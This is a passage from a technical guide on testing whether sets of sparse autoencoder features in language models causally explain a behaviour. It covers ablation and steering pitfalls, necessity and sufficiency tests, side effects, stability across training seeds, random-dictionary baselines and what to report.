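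Ablating G at each token separately, and then at all of them together, settles the question. The joint ablation matters because the model may carry the same information at several tokens, so that removing it from only one of them changes nothing. This is the same redundancy as between E and F, but within a single feature.

### Patterns of disagreement and the tests that decide

The table lists the most common patterns. The letters refer to the invented features above.

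| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's decoder direction is close to that of a known cause, but ablating it has no effect. | It is inactive on these prompts (B). | Record its activity, and ablate it on prompts where it is active. |
| A feature is active whenever a known cause is, but its attribution is zero. | It is a bystander (C). | Ablate the two features separately. |
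| Ablating a feature has a clear effect, but the graph leaves it out. | It is a separate cause that acts on different prompts (D). | Ablate it on the prompts where it is active. |
| Gradients and single ablations show nothing, but removing a group has a large effect. | Redundancy (E and F). | Remove each feature, then both, and restore each alone. |
| The gradient is near zero, but ablating the feature alone has a large effect. | Saturation. | Trust the ablation, after checking a second replacement value. |
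| Two features have low cosines with a later feature, but ablating either one switches it off. | They act only together (P and Q). | Measure all four combinations. |
| Activity at the last token predicts no effect, but ablation at every token has one. | The feature acts at another token (G). | Ablate it at one token at a time, then at all of them. |
| Steering produces the behaviour, but ablation doesn't reduce it. | The feature is inactive (B) or has a backup (E). | Check its activity, then ablate it together with possible backups. |
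| Removing a large set has less effect than removing part of it. | Some of the features oppose the behaviour. | Measure the effect of the additional features separately, keeping its sign. |

Gradients can't distinguish saturation from redundancy, but a single ablation can. If F did not exist and E had activity 2, x₄ would still be 2 and the slope would still be zero, but ablating E would now lower y by 1. *AtP* describes the same problem in attention.

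Zhang and Wang's second-order correction would not help in this case, because the curvature at x₄ = 2 is also zero. Their version with several smaller steps would help, since with five steps it estimates the drop at 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

Tiwari and colleagues removed features that were both aligned with the probe and high in gradient sensitivity. Removing more of these features changed more of the model's answers, up to about 96 features. Beyond that, fewer answers changed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the model the other way, so removing them partly cancelled the effect of removing the others.

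Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the feature's role. On prompts 1 to 4, adding more of E's direction leaves y at 2, because x₄ is already past the point where increasing it changes y. On prompts 5 to 8, the same edit raises y by 1. Bal once measured a steering effect of exactly zero after pushing in the wrong direction, into a region where the output's ReLU cut off the change. It therefore makes sense to steer on prompts that don't already show the behaviour, and to try both signs.

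Methods sometimes disagree because of how the behaviour is measured. Independent features can look redundant if the measure hardly changes until several of them are removed, as in the voting example for the word after "an". They can also look as if they act only together when the measure is accuracy. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and two independent features each contribute 4, removing either one makes the answer wrong. A researcher should therefore repeat the four combinations using the logit difference as the measure before concluding how two features interact.

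## Testing a set of features before calling it responsible

A researcher can find a set of features that affects a behaviour and still draw a false conclusion about the model. The set may affect the behaviour only on the prompts used to find it, damage unrelated behaviour, or fail to reappear when the SAE is retrained. Steering can also mislead, as when setting one published feature to extreme values made a model decline far more questions, but values in the feature's natural range hardly changed its answers. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the model and the original SAE, and leave those that need another dictionary until last.

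### New prompts in new wording

A researcher who picks the best of thousands of features will include some that did well by chance and some that respond to a recurring word. The researcher can catch the chance results by fixing the features, layer, tokens and behaviour measure, then repeating the ablation on prompts that weren't used to select the features. Those prompts also need new wording to expose features tied to particular words. In Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning features, paraphrases that kept the reasoning could stop candidate features from activating, and Munigety's name features lost about half their effect when the sentences changed.

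Che and Li applied this check to 147 SAE features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The published test sentences share their nouns with the sentences used to select the features, so Che and Li built 232 pairs with new nouns. The features still accounted for about 95% of the difference between sentences that need a singular verb and those that need a plural one.

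Rewording prompts also revealed a feature that tracks whether the model recognises a name but doesn't explain why recognised names improve its answers. Gemma 2 2B has a published "known entity" feature, which is more active on names the model recognises. Che and Li asked the same question with a common name and with a rare alias, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name, and the feature was more active. Copying the whole activation vector from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so that vector contained the useful information. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

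### Necessity and sufficiency at natural values

The same model has an "unknown entity" feature. When Che and Li steered with it on 400 questions about unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities, the share the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. But this steering pushed the feature beyond any value it took on ordinary prompts. When they set it to a high but natural value at the last token of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value at that token alone raised the share by 12 points. The published steering probably had a larger effect because it also changed every later token of the prompt.

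To test whether natural values matter, Che and Li exchanged them between matched prompts. Let c₁ be a prompt about an unfamiliar name, c₀ a matched prompt about a familiar one, and z₁ and z₀ the feature's values on them. Y(c, z) is the behaviour measure on prompt c when the feature has value z, and Δ is the natural difference, Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀). Averaged over the pairs,

installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / Δ

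removal = [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / Δ

Installing the features tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. In a further test, called rescue, researchers edit an earlier part of the model to weaken the behaviour, then restore the features to their natural values and measure what share of the loss is recovered.

The table also includes "familiarity directions", which Che and Li made by subtracting the average activation on one kind of name from the average on the other.

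| What they exchanged | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The agreement features pass all three tests, but the unknown-entity feature does not. Gemma declined 41 more of the 148 questions about unfamiliar names than of the matched questions, and installing the feature's value narrowed that gap by the equivalent of 5 answers. None of the four results for the two single features clearly differs from zero. Moving a refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points on 100 other prompts, which shows that the method can detect real effects.

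This is good evidence that the unknown-entity feature can control the behaviour, but that the values it normally takes contribute little. It does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because removing a feature also has little effect when other parts of the model can do the same job. The Llama direction fits that pattern, since installing it nearly reproduces the behaviour but removing it changes little. The removal may have had little effect because it edited only a single token. Removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

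For SAE features, a sufficiency test must also deal with the reconstruction error, which tests on communities of neurons avoid. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, measured how much of the name task in GPT-2 small depends on it. They replaced the SAE's reconstruction x̂ with the average activation vector x̄ and kept the error:

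x′ = x̄ + (x − x̂)

If the SAE's error contains nothing relevant, replacing the activation vector with its average plus the error does as much damage as replacing it with the average alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 in the intact model, 0.3 with the average alone and 1.8 with the average plus the error. Adding the error then restores half of the lost logit difference, so no set of features from that SAE can account for the whole behaviour. SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on sentences from the task did well on this test, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

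### Side effects on other tasks

Editing a set of features may weaken the behaviour by damaging the model in general, as happened with some of the verb groups in the steering experiments by Deng and colleagues. To check, the researcher applies the same edit to other tasks and to ordinary text, and compares the losses with those from matched controls. It helps to include tasks that share the format of the original prompts, and to record log-probabilities as well as accuracy.

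The text that activates a feature is a poor guide to its side effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most features responded to only one of these concepts. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment or the past tense, they chose the feature with the highest attribution and set it to five times its highest activity. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much every concept had changed:

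selectivity = size of the effect on the intended concept / total size of the effects on other concepts

The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings, and 0.62 in the other. A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to about four times the intended effect, though they are spread over several concepts, so each may be smaller than the intended effect. Some features scored above 1. The edits were also very large, and ablating the same features might have fewer side effects.

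Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). Features can therefore have predictable joint effects without being specific to one concept, so a researcher needs to test for both properties.

### Interactions within the set

A list of single-feature effects is misleading if the features are redundant or act only together. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma and colleagues propose measuring this problem with the additivity residual, which is the share of the variance in effect across random subsets of features that remains after fitting the best sum of single-feature effects.

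Suppose two features are redundant, so either one alone can keep a behaviour measure at 1. Across the four subsets of these features, the measure is 0, 1, 1 and 1, which has a variance of 3/16. The best sum of single effects leaves a variance of 1/16 unexplained, so the residual is 1/3 of the total. If the features act only together, the values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the residual is again 1/3. If they act independently, the residual is 0.

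For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was only 0.022. But the residual can be low even when two features are redundant. Adding twelve independent features with an effect of 1 each to the redundant pair above raises the total variance from 3/16 to 51/16 and lowers the residual to 0.02, although the pair is as redundant as before. A researcher should therefore also fit an interaction for each pair and look at the largest interactions.

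Steering several features at once has less predictable effects. In the steering test on MMLU-Pro, the features' individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding an interaction term for every pair still left 39%. So the researcher needs to test the exact combination of features and the steering strength that the claim is about.

The same experiments provide some evidence that SAE features are better units than arbitrary directions. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues mixed the contributions of the 16 most active features into 16 other vectors with the same span and the same sum. Single effects explained the behaviour less well for these mixtures than for the original features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In the Mistral example, the residual rose from 0.022 to 0.120.

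### A second SAE or training seed

A feature may appear in only one training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, where each SAE had about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the others.

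Many unmatched features still had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature.

The features with the largest effects are probably more stable than these averages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 small. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They then compared removing features that almost always reappeared with removing features that almost never did. They removed four times as many of the unstable features to make up for their lower activity, but removing the stable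 ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have divided the same space differently. Suppose one SAE has the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

No direction in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both SAEs can represent the activation vector (1, 1, 1) by giving each of their three features an activity of 1, so removing all three subtracts the same vector in either case. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the unstable features in real SAEs differed from run to run but together spanned much the same directions.

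Repeating the whole search in a second SAE is better than looking only for close copies of the original features. If the two searches find sets of features with different decoder directions but similar joint effects, the result supports a claim about the space the two sets share, but not about the individual features.

The type of SAE matters as well as the seed. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares features that stand for a single word across several models and types of SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating these features lowered the logit of their word significantly more than ablating control features with similar activity. The effect depended on depth. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, but early ablations caused more disturbance in the layers between the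 ablation and the output.

For Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper draws a larger contrast with the Llama Scope SAEs. After ablation, the word's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of Llama Scope features, compared with 62–71% of Gemma Scope features on the two Gemma 2 models. This contrast is weaker evidence because the experiments used Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs. A researcher who changes to another SAE should repeat the ablations.

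### A dictionary with random features

With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a search may find some that seem to work even if the SAE has learned little about the model. To measure this risk, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random values. In the causal editing test, a program chooses features to swap between two prompts to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving the others.

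The table gives the scores at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The middle column follows from the constraint. A decoder direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

| Constraint on decoder directions | Highest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
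| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of at least 0.8 with the start | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Cosine of at least 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at the start | 0 | 0.55–0.56 |

An ordinary SAE did no better than one whose directions had to stay fairly close to random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The results support this, but they don't show that training the decoder is useless. Random directions in this model are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning, and the encoder was also free to learn. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the score fell most of the way to 0.5.

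Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, which gives more direct evidence about whether SAEs find the right features. They built artificial activation vectors with 100 entries by combining known directions, about 20 at a time out of 3,200. Some directions were active much more often than others, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were among the most frequently active. When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the outcome depends heavily on the type of SAE and the data.

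To check a located set, a researcher can run the same search on an SAE with random decoder directions, select the same number of features, and compare the effects of removing each set, allowing for the size of each edit. If the random dictionary does as well, the original ablation result still holds, because subtracting a known vector did change the model's output. But the result is no longer evidence that the vector is one of the model's own units, that its label is right, or that no other set would have the same effect.

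### Comparison with directions built from labels

A random dictionary shows how much a poor set of features can achieve. For a concept that the researcher can label, a supervised dictionary shows how much a good set can achieve. Makelov and colleagues built one for the name task by averaging activation vectors. The direction for "Mary" is

u(Mary) = average x when Mary is the right answer − average x over all prompts

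To change the answer from Mary to John, they added u(John) − u(Mary) to the activation vector. They counted the edit as successful if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when they copied in the activation from a real prompt where John was the answer. They built similar directions for the repeated name and for the order of the names.

They then tried to make the same changes by removing one SAE feature and adding another. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised directions, but two newer types, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive. The comparison favoured the SAEs because they had trained on the task's own sentences. The TopK SAEs also used exactly three active features, the number of attributes in the supervised dictionary. ReLU SAEs trained on general text did even worse.

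SAEs with fixed random decoders did significantly worse here too. Korznikov and colleagues may have found closer results partly because the editing program in their study can combine many features, while Makelov and colleagues allowed only two. Limiting the number of features therefore makes a random baseline more informative.

Supervised methods also performed better in other studies. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, probes identified the concepts more accurately than any SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the familiarity direction eliminated 61% of the difference in declined questions, while removing the unknown-entity feature at the same layer and token eliminated 7%. The SAE feature seems to represent only a small part of what the model uses there.

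Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs are often worse at detecting or steering a known concept, but argue that they are still valuable for discovering unknown ones. A probe needs labels, so someone must already have thought of the concept. An SAE can suggest concepts without labels, such as possible reasons why readers click on a headline. This makes SAEs useful at the start of a search, when the researcher doesn't know which concepts matter, but it doesn't validate any particular feature. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, the researcher can collect labelled prompts, build a supervised direction, and run the same tests on the SAE feature and the supervised direction. If the supervised direction has a much larger effect, the SAE has probably found the right concept but only part of its representation.

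### What to report

Small choices in an intervention can change its result, so a report should state them all. The agreement features provide an example.

| What to state | In the agreement test |
|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | The logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb |
| Replacement value | Each feature's value on the matching sentence with the other number |
| Positions | The last token before the verb, at six places in the residual stream |
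| Error term | Left in place |
| Controls | Edits that should change nothing |
| Selection data | Published annotations, with new nouns for the test |

For a newly found set, researchers should also use matched random features as controls and report those features' effects as numbers. The selection data should include how many features and settings they tried, because a larger search finds more features that work by chance.

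The report should also state how the researcher wrote the new values into the model. Che and Li first added the required multiples of the decoder directions. When the SAE re-encoded the edited vector, the feature values were not exactly those requested, because the features' encoder and decoder directions overlap imperfectly. A more elaborate edit matched the requested values far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the activation vector itself as input, not the SAE's encoding of it, so two edits that give the features nearly the same values can still have different effects.
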